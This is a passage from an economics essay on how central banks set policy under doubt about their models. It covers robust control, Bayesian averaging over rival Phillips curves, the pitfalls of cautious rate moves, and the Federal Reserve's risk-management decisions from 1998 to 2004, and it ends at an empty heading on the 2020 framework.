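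Barlevy also considers Lars Svensson's objection that very unlikely models can determine a robust policy. He replies that a policymaker without probabilities has no grounds for calling the worst case unlikely, and that the best policy for the worst case is usually close to the best in similar cases. The first reply holds only while the bank has no evidence about its models, and central banks usually have some. On sure losses, he points out that people who maximise expected utility are vulnerable to certain other series of losing bets, so avoiding such bets doesn't settle the argument for either side. But he finds a gap in the theory behind minimax. Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions concern a person's preferences in one decision problem. They don't imply that someone who uses minimax there should use it in the next problem, let alone adopt it as a general rule.

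More recent theory separates two doubts that this debate often mixed together. A bank may be unsure which of its models is right, and it may suspect that none of them is. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, keep "ambiguity" for the first and call the second "misspecification". Their decision-maker has a list of "structured" models, each with a scientific rationale. Around them are "unstructured" models, which have no rationale and only represent ways in which the list could be wrong. In terms of losses, each policy gets the score

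the largest value, over all models p, of: expected loss under p − θ × distance from p to the nearest listed model

and the bank chooses the policy with the lowest score. Distance can again be relative entropy. If θ is infinite, only the listed models count, and the bank follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's criterion. With a single listed model, the rule is Hansen and Sargent's robust control.

The earlier one-period example can illustrate both doubts. Suppose model A forecasts an overshoot of 1 point and model B an overshoot of 2. The table gives the bank's best step.

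| Models on the list | The bank is sure that one is right | The bank fears that none is (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Adding B to the list doubles the step, while doubting the whole list raises it by only a third, even at a θ that implies much more fear than 25 years of data would support. At least in this example, the choice of models matters more than how much they are distrusted, which supports Sims. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote the statistician George Box's warning against worrying about mice "when there are tigers abroad". Their theory shows how to guard against both, but it takes the list of models as given.

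In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026), the range of probabilities that the decision-maker considers shrinks towards a single one as evidence builds up, while a separate penalty deals with misspecification. Keeping the two separate makes sense, because evidence that one model beats the others on a list doesn't show that it is right. Formenti studies people who interact repeatedly and see only part of the results. They can hold a wrong belief indefinitely if their own actions never produce evidence against it. Better feedback reduces the number of situations where this can happen. A central bank that never changes its policy may likewise never learn that the model behind it is wrong.

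### A discredited model that still decided policy

By the early 1970s, US data suggested that a country could not permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Yet inflation stayed high for another decade. To see whether doubt about models could explain this, Cogley and Sargent calculated what a central bank would have done if it had considered three versions of the Phillips curve and updated the probability of each every quarter.

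| Model | Can planned inflation lower unemployment? | Probability at the end of 1959 | During the 1960s | By 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson–Solow | Yes, permanently | 98% | Nearly 100% | Almost zero |
| Solow–Tobin | Yes, for a time | 1% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Lucas–Sargent | No, only surprise inflation can | 1% | Almost zero | Nearly 100% |

The starting probabilities reflect that economists had not yet developed the second and third models in 1959. The Samuelson–Solow model lost its support when inflation and unemployment rose together in the early 1970s. The probability of the Lucas–Sargent model reached about 50% by 1973.

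Each quarter, the bank re-estimates the three models and chooses the inflation plan with the lowest expected loss, averaged over the models by their probabilities. It gives equal weight to inflation and unemployment. If it believed only the Lucas–Sargent model, it would always aim for zero inflation, since planned inflation only does harm in that model. But it doesn't aim for zero, even when that model's probability is close to 100%. At the end of 1975, it plans to bring inflation down from 7.75% to only 6.25% over two years.

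The other two models cause this caution. Under a zero-inflation policy, unemployment in the Solow–Tobin model would have grown without limit on the estimates available before 1976. The same was true of the Samuelson–Solow model for most of 1975 to 1985. The bank's formula counts that as an infinite loss, which is still infinite when multiplied by any positive probability. The bank therefore can't choose zero inflation until neither model implies an infinite loss, which happens in 1985.

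This bank is Bayesian, which shows that an unlikely model can determine policy even when a bank averages over models. A large finite loss can be enough. A model with a probability of 1% and a loss of 1,000 adds as much to the expected loss as a certain loss of 10. When Cogley and Sargent raised the Solow–Tobin model's starting probability from 1% to 60%, the bank's plans for the 1970s hardly changed.

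Much of the predicted disaster came from using unemployment to explain inflation rather than the reverse. By the early 1970s, inflation and unemployment in the same quarter were almost unrelated. If economists use unemployment to explain inflation, this weak relationship implies that it takes a huge amount of unemployment to lower inflation a little. On the late-1975 estimates, lowering inflation by one point for two years would have cost 25% of a year's GDP in the Solow–Tobin model and 58% in the Samuelson–Solow model. If economists instead use inflation to explain unemployment, the same weak relationship implies that inflation can fall with hardly any effect on unemployment, and the estimated cost in both models falls below 1% of GDP. Cogley and Sargent report that models of this second kind fitted the data competitively.

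The infinite losses also depend on the bank evaluating zero inflation as if it would keep to that policy forever, although it actually reconsiders every quarter. A real central bank would have changed course long before unemployment grew without limit. Cogley and Sargent partly address this by giving less weight to the distant future, and find that even a discount rate of 20% a year leaves the general picture the same. But discounting doesn't account for the bank's ability to change course.

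Their calculations show only that a nearly abandoned model could have delayed disinflation. In the 1970s, the hypothetical bank's preferred inflation rate was often higher and more volatile than actual inflation. Cogley and Sargent also cite the economist Arthur Okun, who wrote in 1978 that using a recession to lower inflation would cost about $200 billion per percentage point, then roughly a tenth of GDP. But Okun and his colleagues thought the pessimistic models were probably right. If the Federal Reserve agreed with them, it was acting on its main forecast rather than insuring against an unlikely one.

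Other explanations do not require a list of models. Sargent, Williams and Zha, in *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, trace the inflation to a central bank that relied on a single wrong Phillips curve and kept re-estimating it. *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* attributes it to policymakers who underestimated the persistence of inflation and the natural rate of unemployment.

### Aiming at the right error

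Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003), in *Avoiding Nash Inflation*, compared several ways of handling doubt in an artificial economy, where they knew what the central bank had got wrong. Only surprise inflation lowers unemployment in this economy. The bank doesn't know that the public's expectations follow its own policy, so it estimates a simple trade-off between inflation and unemployment from recent data and tries to exploit it. Inflation climbs towards 5%, which Tetlow and von zur Muehlen call the Nash level. There, the public expects the inflation it gets, and the bank sees no gain in creating more. Occasionally, a run of random shocks makes the trade-off seem to disappear. The bank then brings inflation down to about zero, until the trade-off reappears in new data and the bank tries to exploit it again.

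The table shows the average loss under each approach, relative to a bank that ignores its doubts.

| What the bank does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ignores its doubts | 1.00 |
| Bayesian, using the estimated margins of error | 1.07 |
| Bayesian, with the margins of error multiplied by 5 | 1.26 |
| Guards against errors of any kind, mildly | 1.03 |
| Guards against errors of any kind, strongly | 1.64 |
| Guards against errors of any kind, as much as the method allows | 2.52 |
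| Guards against errors in the trade-off, up to 0.2 standard errors | 1.10 |
| Guards against errors in the trade-off, up to 0.25 standard errors | 0.79 |
| Guards against errors in the trade-off, up to 2 standard errors | 0.90 |
| For comparison: commits to zero inflation | 0.77 |
| For comparison: stays at the Nash level | 1.54 |

Guarding against errors of any kind makes matters worse because the bank still believes in the trade-off. Its imagined opponent raises unemployment, and the bank responds with more inflation, which it believes will lower unemployment. When the bank guards against errors most strongly, inflation swings wildly.

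The focused bank instead asks what would happen if its estimate of the trade-off were wrong. When inflation is positive, the worst case is that inflation fails to lower unemployment or even raises it, so the bank brings inflation down. Inflation then fluctuates around zero and never climbs to 5%. The Bayesian bank doubts the same estimate but treats the error as sampling error. The error actually comes from the bank's own effect on expectations, which the margins of error don't measure.

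These results support aiming robustness at a specific weakness, but with two reservations. First, the benefit appears abruptly. Widening the range from 0.2 to 0.25 standard errors turns a result worse than ignoring doubt into nearly the best possible one, and a real bank couldn't choose the range that precisely. Second, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen knew where to aim because they had built the economy themselves. They conclude that a policymaker needs at least a broad idea of where the error lies.

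### Who decides which models count

Unlike the hiker in the forest, who knows every place where the road could be, a central bank has no list of possibilities to start from. Somebody has to write one, usually the staff who built the reference model. If Sims is right about how economists treat disputed questions, these are the people most likely to leave out the doubt that matters. It would be safer to let critics, including people from outside the bank, nominate models too. Each critic should have to state what their model predicts under each policy being considered and what evidence would count against it. That requirement would keep out vague fears without letting the staff decide which worries to take seriously.

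Removing a model is harder than adding one. A bank that keeps every model anyone proposes may find that no policy avoids disaster in all of them. Cogley and Sargent mention a remedy called Occam's window, from the statisticians David Madigan and Adrian Raftery, which drops any model whose probability falls below a set threshold. In the 1970s, this would have removed the two models that blocked disinflation. But the probability of one of them, the Solow–Tobin model, later rose, and from the early 1980s it and the Lucas–Sargent model were the two most probable. A bank that uses a threshold should therefore keep testing the models it has dropped and bring them back if their probability recovers.

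A fixed threshold also ignores the size of the possible gains and losses. Suppose that disinflation brings a gain of 2 if the leading model is right and a loss of 98 if its rival is right. On average, disinflation is then worthwhile only if the rival's probability is below 2%. If the bank could notice the problem and reverse course after losing 8, the limit would be 20%. The bank should therefore find out where the large loss comes from before arguing over whether a model's probability is 1% or 3%. In the 1970s, it would have found that the loss came partly from how economists had set up an equation and partly from the assumption that the bank could never change its mind. Correcting either could have let the bank disinflate faster without ruling out any model.

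The data may not settle the matter. Vansteenberghe cites Sargent's 1976 result that two models can fit the data equally well while policy follows one rule, and differ only in their predictions of what happens when the rule changes. In Cogley and Sargent's exercise, the models' probabilities shifted partly because policy kept changing. A central bank that avoids disinflation because of a model it doubts may never produce the evidence needed to rule that model out.

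In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose giving each model a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, rather than either keeping it or removing it. The bank multiplies its regret in each model by this number before applying minimax regret. In the opening example, the small rise had a regret of 2 whether inflation faded or persisted, while holding had a regret of 5 if inflation persisted and none if it faded. If persistence has full membership, the committee chooses the small rise. If its membership falls below 0.4, the weighted regret from holding falls below 2, and the committee holds. The same weights work less well with ordinary minimax, because giving a model more weight can move the choice away from the policy that is best in that model.

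Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to add up to one, so the bank can downgrade one model without upgrading the others. It can also reserve some membership for "none of the above", if it is willing to limit how much better or worse one policy could turn out than another in a situation nobody has described. Dominitz and Manski think that Cogley and Sargent should have done this for 1959, instead of giving probabilities of 1% to two models that nobody had yet invented. They don't yet know whether real decision-makers can choose such numbers sensibly. A committee that tries this should record who chose each number and why, since the choice between a membership of 0.3 and 0.5 for persistence would decide whether it raised interest rates.

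## Allowing for how the public reacts

In Brainard's problem, a committee faces the same overshoot whether it is bold or cautious. An engineer can safely assume something similar about an aircraft, because its motion doesn't depend on expectations about the autopilot. But people who set prices and wages try to guess what the central bank will do. If they know that it responds weakly when in doubt, they plan for the inflation that will remain, and their plans add to inflation.

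### When the public foresees caution

Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, add the public's expectations to Brainard's problem. In their simplest model,

inflation = expected inflation + shock − a × real interest rate

with inflation measured from its target and the interest rate from its normal level. The public forms its expectations one period ahead. The bank takes them as given and doesn't know a, the effect of its policy. It therefore follows Brainard's formula and offsets only part of the pressure on inflation, which is the sum of the shock and expected inflation. If a averages 1 with a variance of 0.25, as before, the bank offsets 80%.

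Suppose a shock of size s lasts long enough for the public to see it coming. The table follows the public's reasoning.

| Expected inflation | Pressure on inflation | Amount the bank offsets | Inflation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | 0.80s | 0.20s |
| 0.20s | 1.20s | 0.96s | 0.24s |
| 0.24s | 1.24s | 0.99s | 0.248s |
| 0.25s | 1.25s | s | 0.25s |

In the first row, people expect inflation to be on target, but the bank leaves 0.20s. People who foresee this expect 0.20s, which adds to the pressure, and the bank leaves a fifth of that too. Expectations settle at 0.25s, the only value at which the bank leaves exactly what people expect. This matches the general formula of Dupraz and colleagues, (1/α − 1)s, where α is the share the bank offsets.

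By then, the bank has raised the real interest rate enough to offset all of s, as a bank without doubts would have done, yet inflation is still 0.25s above target. For a shock of 2 points, the cautious bank planned a step of 1.6, with an expected loss of 0.80. It ends up taking a step of 2 with inflation half a point above target, for an expected loss of 1.25. A bank known to ignore its doubts would also have taken a step of 2, but with inflation expected to be on target and an expected loss of 1.

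The cautious bank can't keep the real rate lower, because output in this model departs from normal only when inflation surprises people, and people can't expect to be surprised. If everyone foresees a shock, the real rate has to offset it fully. The bank's caution affects only how much inflation comes with the shock.

The model makes strong assumptions. The bank acts under discretion, and its average guess about the strength of policy is correct. Unlike the bank, the public knows how the economy works, and it also knows how the bank makes decisions. The bank's only doubt is about how strongly interest rates affect spending. If it also doubted how strongly spending affects inflation, its doubt would be correlated with the shocks, and Brainard's argument for a smaller step would be weaker from the start. The bank cares only about inflation, but the bias remains if it cares about output too.

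The assumption about the public is the hardest to accept. *Managing Households' Expectations with Unconventional Policies* reports that households, unlike experts, did not react to central banks' announcements about future interest rates, so they are unlikely to know how a bank handles model doubt. A second version of the model assumes the public knows less. Only 25% of firms update their information each quarter, and the bank wants to offset 75% of a long-lasting fall in demand. At first few firms notice the shock, and the bank can cut rates as cautiously as it wants. As more firms notice, expected inflation falls and the bank has to cut further, until the real rate is as low as a bank without doubts would have set it. Because expected inflation has fallen, the stated interest rate ends up lower than that bank would have set it. A bank that cuts cautiously can therefore reach the effective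 lower bound when a bolder one would have stayed above it.

Caution works better against short-lived shocks. In a third version, firms look ahead to next quarter's inflation. With standard values, a bank that wants to offset 80% of a shock does so if the shock lasts one quarter. If half of the shock carries over each quarter, the bank moves the real rate by 89% of the amount needed to offset the shock fully, and if 95% carries over, by 99%.

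Under commitment, the bank would set the same interest rates as in the first model, but foreseen shocks would not move inflation off target. The bank would still respond cautiously to shocks that nobody foresaw, since expectations can't react to those in advance. If a bank can't commit, Dupraz and colleagues suggest appointing someone less worried about uncertainty than society is. If the public foresees half of the variation in shocks, then by their formula the appointee should offset about 90% of the pressure instead of 80%. The appointee overreacts somewhat to surprises, but foreseen shocks do less damage. If the public foresees every shock, the appointee should ignore the uncertainty completely.

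In a shorter article, *A pitfall of cautiousness*, the three economists acknowledge that their model is too simple to show how much harm following Brainard's advice does in practice. They also accept that a bank may have other reasons to move gradually.

### When pessimism helps

In apparent contrast, Dennis (2010) concludes in *How Robustness Can Lower the Cost of Discretion* that a bank that fears errors in its model can do better than one that trusts its model, even if the model is right.

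In an invented example, inflation equals next quarter's expected inflation, plus a shock, minus the output that the bank gives up. The shock starts at 3 points and halves every quarter, and the bank's loss is inflation squared plus lost output squared. A bank under discretion treats expectations as fixed when it decides each quarter. In the first quarter, it gives up 2 points of output and leaves inflation at 2. If people knew the bank would always respond more strongly, they would expect less inflation next quarter, which would lower inflation today. The bank does too little about inflation because it ignores this benefit.

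The bank now faces the imagined opponent from the one-period game of robust control. When the penalty θ is 2, guarding against this opponent leads the bank to give inflation misses twice as much weight as it otherwise would. The table shows the first quarter for several values of θ, assuming that the reference model is right and the public knows it.

| θ | Inflation | Lost output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
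| Infinite (no doubt) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 2.40 | **7.20** |
| 1.25 | 0.55 | 2.73 | 7.74 |
| 1.05 | 0.14 | 2.93 | 8.61 |

At θ = 2, pessimism lowers inflation by 0.8 points and output by only 0.4 points, because people expect the stronger response to continue. At θ = 1.05, the bank is so pessimistic that it does worse than it would with no doubt. If the shock lasted only one quarter, any pessimism would raise the loss, because people would have no future inflation to expect from it.

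Dennis uses a fuller model and sets the detection-error probability at 10%. The bank's main fear is that shocks last slightly longer than it thinks, with a persistence of about 0.545 instead of 0.50. This small change makes the bank raise rates about a third more after a supply shock. The public expects the stronger response, so it expects inflation to stay closer to target than if the bank had no doubts. The bank's loss falls in almost all the settings Dennis tries, though usually by much less than if the bank could commit. In one setting with short-lived supply shocks, the loss rises, but by at most 0.25%. Dennis concludes that a country whose central bank can't commit may benefit from a governor who is "suitably pessimistic" about how inflationary shocks will be.

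In both papers, a bank under discretion does better by responding more strongly to inflation than its own calculations recommend, so the papers agree more than they seem to. Doubt about the strength of policy makes the bank's response, already too weak, even weaker, while fear of persistent inflation strengthens it and partly corrects the problem. A government choosing a governor would need to know which of these doubts a candidate has, since "cautious" could describe either.

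Pessimism can also raise inflation if the bank wants more output than the economy can sustain. The public expects such a bank to create extra inflation, so average inflation rises without any lasting gain in output. Giordani and Söderlind (2004), in *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, found that robust policy under discretion increases this inflation bias. They also found that inflation and output vary more when the public plans for the worst, even if the bank doesn't.

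### When households fear the worst

Sims thought worst-case choice was better as a description of how the public behaves than as advice for a central bank. In *Ambiguity, Monetary Policy and Trend Inflation*, Masolo and Monti (2017) work out what would follow if the public did behave this way. In their model, households don't fully trust the bank to follow its rule, so they consider a range of possible interest rates and act as if the most harmful one were the actual rate.

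Suppose they act as if the rate will be m points below what the rule requires. Saving looks less attractive, so they spend more and inflation rises. The bank raises its rate by g points for each extra point of inflation. The economy settles when the real rate that households believe they face is back to normal, which happens at

long-run inflation = target + m/(g − 1)

With Taylor's response of 1.5, one point of doubt keeps inflation 2 points above target indefinitely, even though the bank follows its rule exactly. A response of 2 would halve the excess. Households fear that the interest rate will be too low, rather than too high, because high inflation does more harm than low inflation in this model. It leaves firms that can't yet change their prices selling too cheaply and having to meet very high demand.

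Masolo and Monti measure doubt by how much professional forecasters disagree about the current quarter's interest rate. In 1981 and 1982, the gap between high and low forecasts was about 2 percentage points. With m set to half that gap, the model gives long-run inflation of about 3.5% to 4%, close to other estimates for the time. As disagreement shrank over the next two decades, its estimate fell to about 2%. After 2010, with rates near the lower bound, forecasters' errors could only be on the high side. Households in the model then feared rates that were too high, which would explain inflation below target.

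The fit is impressive for such a simple formula, but it isn't strong evidence that doubt caused the inflation. Forecasters' disagreement is an indirect measure of what households fear, and inflation and interest rates were hard to predict in the early 1980s for other reasons. A survey from late 2007 also gives only weak support. Forecasters who thought the Federal Reserve had a numerical target expected average inflation of 2.12% over ten years, against 2.25% for those who didn't, but there were too few forecasters for the difference to mean much.

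The best remedy in this model is for the bank to explain its policy better, which narrows the range of rates that households fear. If some doubt remains, Masolo and Monti advise the bank to respond more strongly to inflation and to set a slightly higher rate than its rule implies. But if it raises the rate too much, households start to fear high rates instead, and inflation falls below target.

Households' fears also differ with their wealth. Michelacci and Paciello (2020), in *Ambiguous Policy Announcements*, point out that a central bank's promise to keep rates low and let inflation rise is bad news for savers and good news for borrowers. If both plan for the worst, savers act as if the bank will keep its promise and borrowers act as if it won't. Suppose keeping the promise would move £2 from a saver to a borrower. The saver cuts spending because she expects to lose £2, while the borrower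 doesn't yet count on gaining anything. Together they feel £2 poorer, so the announcement raises spending less than it would if everyone believed it.

In a 2016 draft, Michelacci and Paciello looked for this pattern in Italy after the European Central Bank promised in July 2013 to keep rates low for an extended period. People's inflation forecasts rose relative to actual inflation in provinces with more savers, by about 0.09 points for each standard deviation in the share of savers. The draft's model implied that the promise reduced output, but the published version concludes more modestly that households' fears weaken such announcements.

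Doubt about monetary policy may not be what worries households most. In a later study of British households, *Ambiguity Aversion and Heterogeneity in Households' Beliefs* (2024), Michelacci and Paciello estimate that uncertainty as a whole lowers output substantially, but that uncertainty about monetary policy accounts for little of that loss. Even if a central bank explained its policy perfectly, the public would still be fearful about other things.

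### When the bank doesn't know how expectations form

In the models so far, the public knows a good deal about how the bank behaves. Gust, Herbst and López-Salido (2025), in *Optimal Monetary Policy with Uncertain Private Sector Foresight*, assume people think carefully only about the near future. Some plan one year ahead and others eight. Beyond that, they rely on beliefs they slowly update from past experience. A long period of high inflation can therefore raise expected long-run inflation even if the bank's target hasn't changed. Economists call this an inflation scare.

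A bank in this economy has a reason to act before a scare begins. Every point of inflation it allows today raises the inflation people will expect later, and the bank will have to give up output to bring those expectations down. Gust and colleagues find that the bank should respond even more strongly if it doesn't know how many people will plan only a year ahead. This doubt works like doubt about persistence, since the bank can't tell how much of the inflation it allows will turn into expectations.

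The extra insurance reduces output. In simulations by Gust and colleagues, the bank keeps long-run expectations closer to target but runs a greater risk of a deep slump. They applied the model to the Federal Reserve's position in March 2023 and found that guarding against a scare called for a notably higher interest rate and brought sizable gains. But they estimated the model on data from 1966 to 2007, which include the scares of the 1970s, so the size of the gains depends on whether people in 2023 still formed beliefs the same way.

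This danger can arise even if the public understands nothing about robust control or Brainard. A bank can still suffer for being too timid when people look only at past inflation, though more slowly than when they foresee its timidity.

### Should a bank publish its worst case?

In the one-period game of robust control, the bank took a step of 1.33 instead of 1 when the forecast overshoot was 2 points and θ was 2. Outsiders who see only the forecast and the step may conclude that the bank privately expects an overshoot of 2.67, which would normally justify that step. By publishing the worst case, the bank can explain what it is insuring against and let outsiders judge whether the danger is plausible.

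But people may mistake the worst case for a forecast. After the step of 1.33, the bank expects inflation to be 0.67 points above target, and in its worst case inflation is 1.33 points above. If people plan for the worst case, they add 0.67 points to expected inflation. In a model where expectations feed fully into prices, that is enough to make the worst case come true. The effect would be smaller in practice, because many people would never hear of the figure or wouldn't believe it.

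The confusion arises easily because the worst case contains complete forecasts of inflation, output and interest rates. In the model Dennis uses, inflation varies more in the bank's worst case than it would if the bank trusted its model, but the public correctly expects it to vary less because the bank responds more strongly. A bank that published only the worst case would hide this steadier inflation, which is the main benefit of its policy.

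Even experts interpret central banks' statements differently. In 2011 and 2012, the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep rates low until particular dates. Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues report in *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs* that forecasters agreed rates would stay low but disagreed about why. Some took the statements as a sign of a weak economy, and others as a promise of easier policy. People could disagree in the same way about a published worst case, taking it as a sign either that the bank has bad news or that it is being careful.

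More information doesn't always reduce uncertainty. Announcements about future rates usually make bond markets react less to economic news. But *Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues) found that markets reacted more when the announcement named a date in the near future. One possible explanation in the paper is that market prices become less informative when traders rely on the bank's statement. *Communication of Monetary Policy in Unconventional Times* (Coenen, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2017) found that announcements tied to economic conditions reduced uncertainty more than open-ended ones.

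On balance, a bank that acts on a worst case should publish it as a conditional plan alongside its main forecast. For example, it could say that it expects inflation to fall to 2.5% next year, but that if wages keep rising, inflation might stay at 4%, and it would then raise rates by a further percentage point. Including the rate response matters most, because people then know the bank has one ready, and Masolo and Monti's households would have a narrower range of interest rates to worry about. A bank that doesn't know how it would respond should decide before publishing the scenario.

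### What a credibility problem looks like

The most direct sign that people have begun to doubt the bank will return inflation to target is that their long-run expectations follow current inflation. A bad month may reasonably change what they expect for next year, but it should not change what they expect for ten years from now if they still trust the bank to meet its target.

Caution that the public foresees is harder to spot because nobody's forecast has to be wrong. In the first example, the public and the bank both correctly expect inflation to be 0.25s above target. Counting one-sided forecast errors helps to reveal a bank that underestimates persistence, but it would find nothing here. Staff should compare forecasts with the target instead. If outside forecasters correctly predict, year after year, that inflation will miss the target in the direction of any shock they can see coming,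 the bank may be acting with this kind of caution. This is more likely if the bank also keeps starting with small steps and ends up with the real rate that a bolder bank would have chosen at once.

A third sign is growing disagreement among forecasters about the bank's next decision. They may disagree because they expect different economic news, so Masolo and Monti use forecasts from the middle month of each quarter, when most of the data are out but the interest-rate decision often is not. Disagreement at that point is mostly about the bank. The bank should also ask forecasters why they expect a given rate, since they can agree on the rate while some think it signals trouble.

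If forecasters disagree about the next decision but long-run expectations are steady, the bank can start by explaining its rule more clearly. If long-run expectations are already following inflation, explanation is unlikely to be enough, because the people whose expectations have moved are judging the bank by the inflation they have experienced.

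## Insurance against deflation and slump, 1998–2021

For two decades before 2021, central banks in rich countries worried more about inflation falling too low than rising too high. A bank whose interest rate is already near the floor has little room to fight the next slump, and falling prices raise the real cost of borrowing at any given rate. Several banks therefore set rates lower than their forecasts implied and described the difference as insurance. They chose how much insurance to take by judgement, not by solving for a worst case as in formal robust control.

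### Greenspan's insurance

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors around the world began selling risky assets. The American economy was still growing well. In September, Federal Reserve staff expected growth to slow in 1999, but they forecast unemployment of 5.2% at the end of that year, lower than the rate they thought the economy could sustain. They assumed interest rates would fall by 0.75 percentage points over three quarters. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US rates, made the whole cut in seven weeks.

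Greenspan (2004), in *Risk and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, recalled that the committee had expected satisfactory growth even without a cut. It cut rates anyway because of the small chance that the default would set off a severe financial crisis. The committee weighted the damage by its probability and judged this a more serious threat than the higher inflation the cuts might cause.

Suppose holding the rate leads to no loss if markets stay calm and a loss of 20 if they freeze, while cutting it leads to a loss of 1 if they stay calm and 8 if they freeze. A Bayesian committee cuts if the chance of a freeze is above one in 13, or about 8%. A minimax committee cuts however small the chance, because its worst possible loss is 8 if it cuts and 20 if it holds. If the chance is 10%, both committees cut, so nobody can tell from the decision alone which criterion a committee used.

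The FOMC took out more insurance after the share-price crash of 2000 and the terrorist attacks of September 2001. It cut its rate by 4.75 points during 2001 and to 1%, the lowest in 45 years, by June 2003, although most models did not predict deflation. Greenspan explained the choice by comparing a policy that works best if the main model is right but does a lot of harm if it is wrong with one that works slightly less well in the main model and does little harm in the others. The committee chose something like the second policy, setting a rate it would have considered too low if it had been sure of its forecast.

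This insurance seemed to carry little risk because the committee expected to be able to reverse it. In July 1997 it had already reasoned that any rise in inflation would be gradual and that a limited policy change would deal with it. In November 2001 it wrote that unexpected strength in the economy would be a "highly welcome development" and that it could raise rates in time. The lower bound supports this reasoning, since it limits rate cuts but not increases. But the ability to raise rates only helps if the bank sees the need in time and acts on it.

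### Bayesian policy or robust control?

Greenspan called risk management "an application of Bayesian decisionmaking", while Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chair, compared it to robust control. In *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty*, a talk to a research conference, Kohn (2006) said that much of the work on robust control was "a bit technical and esoteric", but that the idea of basing policy on especially dangerous risks seemed right to him. He thought the Fed might not have kept rates so low for so long after 2003 if it had not worried about the worst effects of deflation.

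Greenspan's description fits the record better. He said the Fed leaned further towards lower rates when a damaging event seemed especially likely, as well as when the damage seemed especially severe, whereas a minimax committee would consider only the severity. Kohn himself claimed only a resemblance. However, Greenspan also admitted that the Fed could quantify only a few risks with any confidence, so its probabilities were often judgements that nobody had written down. His wording was also looser than the Bayesian label implies. In *Monetary Policy under Uncertainty*, Greenspan (2003) described the aim as maximising the probability of achieving the Fed's goals, but a bank that did only that would treat a narrow miss and a depression as equally bad.

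To find out how often this sort of reasoning affected decisions, Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Management for Monetary Policy Near the Zero Lower Bound*, searched Fed records from 1987 to 2008 for cases where the FOMC set a different rate from the one the staff forecast alone would have suggested. Of the 128 meetings from 1993 onwards, they counted 31 (about a quarter) at which uncertainty moved the rate and 14 (about one in nine) at which the committee wanted insurance against a bad outcome. New Zealand officials later quoted the first share in support of their own policy. In both groups of meetings, the FOMC set a lower rate than it otherwise would have about three quarters of the time.

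These counts depend on the readers' judgement. Evans and colleagues also had a computer count the sentences that mentioned uncertainty or insurance, and the results were almost unrelated to their own coding. In March 2007, for example, nearly a third of the sentences explaining the decision mentioned uncertainty, but the doubts pointed in opposite directions and the committee did not act on them. Charles Evans, then president of the Chicago Fed, also had a policy to defend, since he was arguing in 2015 for raising rates later. The paper's models supported a delay of two to three quarters, provided the Fed was ready to raise rates quickly once the danger of returning to the lower bound had passed.

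### Were the committee's forecasts worst cases?

The closest anyone has come to finding formal robust control in the Fed's behaviour is an argument about bad forecasts. In 2008 Christina and David Romer compared the FOMC's published forecasts of inflation and unemployment with those of its staff. The committee had seen the staff forecasts before making its own, yet its forecasts were less accurate. Adding the committee's forecasts to the staff's did not improve predictions of inflation or unemployment, but the differences between the two helped to predict interest rates. The Romers suggested that the committee should leave forecasting to the staff.

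Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, reply that the staff predict what will probably happen, while the committee describes the worst case it wants to guard against. They tested the idea in a small model where the policymaker doubts both how the economy works and what the sustainable rate of unemployment is. In data simulated from this model, the staff forecasts again had smaller errors, with an average squared error for inflation of 3.36 against 4.26 for the committee. The committee's forecasts also added almost nothing to the staff's, and the gap between the two again predicted policy.

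Ellison and Sargent show that low unemployment can be part of a worst case, because together with high inflation it signals worse trouble later. This answers the objection that the real committee was too optimistic about unemployment for its forecasts to be worst cases. On average, its forecasts were 0.13 points above the staff's for inflation but 0.06 points below for unemployment. To match both averages, Ellison and Sargent had to assume that the committee hardly doubted its model of how the economy moves but had strong doubts about the economy's current state.

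The argument shows that the Romers' findings don't prove the committee was incompetent. It is weaker evidence that the committee used robust control. Ellison and Sargent chose two measures of doubt to match two averages, so the match was a weak test. They also made the sustainable rate of unemployment less important than in the model they started from, because otherwise the policymaker's doubts easily made the problem unsolvable. They concede that policymakers are unlikely to describe their forecasts as adjustments for model doubt. A simpler explanation is that committee members had different views and were slightly worse at forecasting than their staff. Vincent Reinhart, a former Fed official, thought they could be "bad forecasters and good policymakers" if those different views improved the decision.

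### Did low rates feed the housing boom?

The FOMC kept its rate at 1% until June 2004 and then raised it a quarter of a point at a time. House prices climbed until 2006, and their collapse helped cause the financial crisis. John Taylor argued in 2007 that the Fed had set rates well below what his rule prescribed, and that following the rule would have prevented much of the housing boom.

Kohn (2007) answered that simple rules take no account of risk management. One measure of underlying inflation had been falling towards 1% in 2003, and the Fed had studied how Japan slid into deflation in the 1990s and concluded that acting early would make interest rates less likely to reach their lower bound if another shock hit. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Fed, added in 2010 that Taylor's rule gives a rate much closer to the actual one if it uses the inflation forecasts available at the time. He also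 found that differences in monetary policy explained little of why house prices rose more in some countries than in others.

The size of the alleged mistake depends heavily on how one measures inflation, because Taylor's rule multiplies any difference between measures by 1.5. Low rates probably encouraged some borrowing, but they weren't necessarily the main cause of the boom, which also relied on reckless lending.

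The episode also shows that insurance arguments can support opposite policies. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2006), Kohn discussed a proposal to set rates somewhat higher than usual during asset-price booms, as limited insurance against a later crash. In 2003 the committee could have set a low rate to insure against deflation or a higher one to insure against a housing crash. Greenspan thought that the Fed couldn't safely prevent bubbles and should deal with the damage afterwards. In January 2004, two years before the housing boom ended, he tentatively concluded that this approach had worked after the share-price crash.

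### The American framework of 2020

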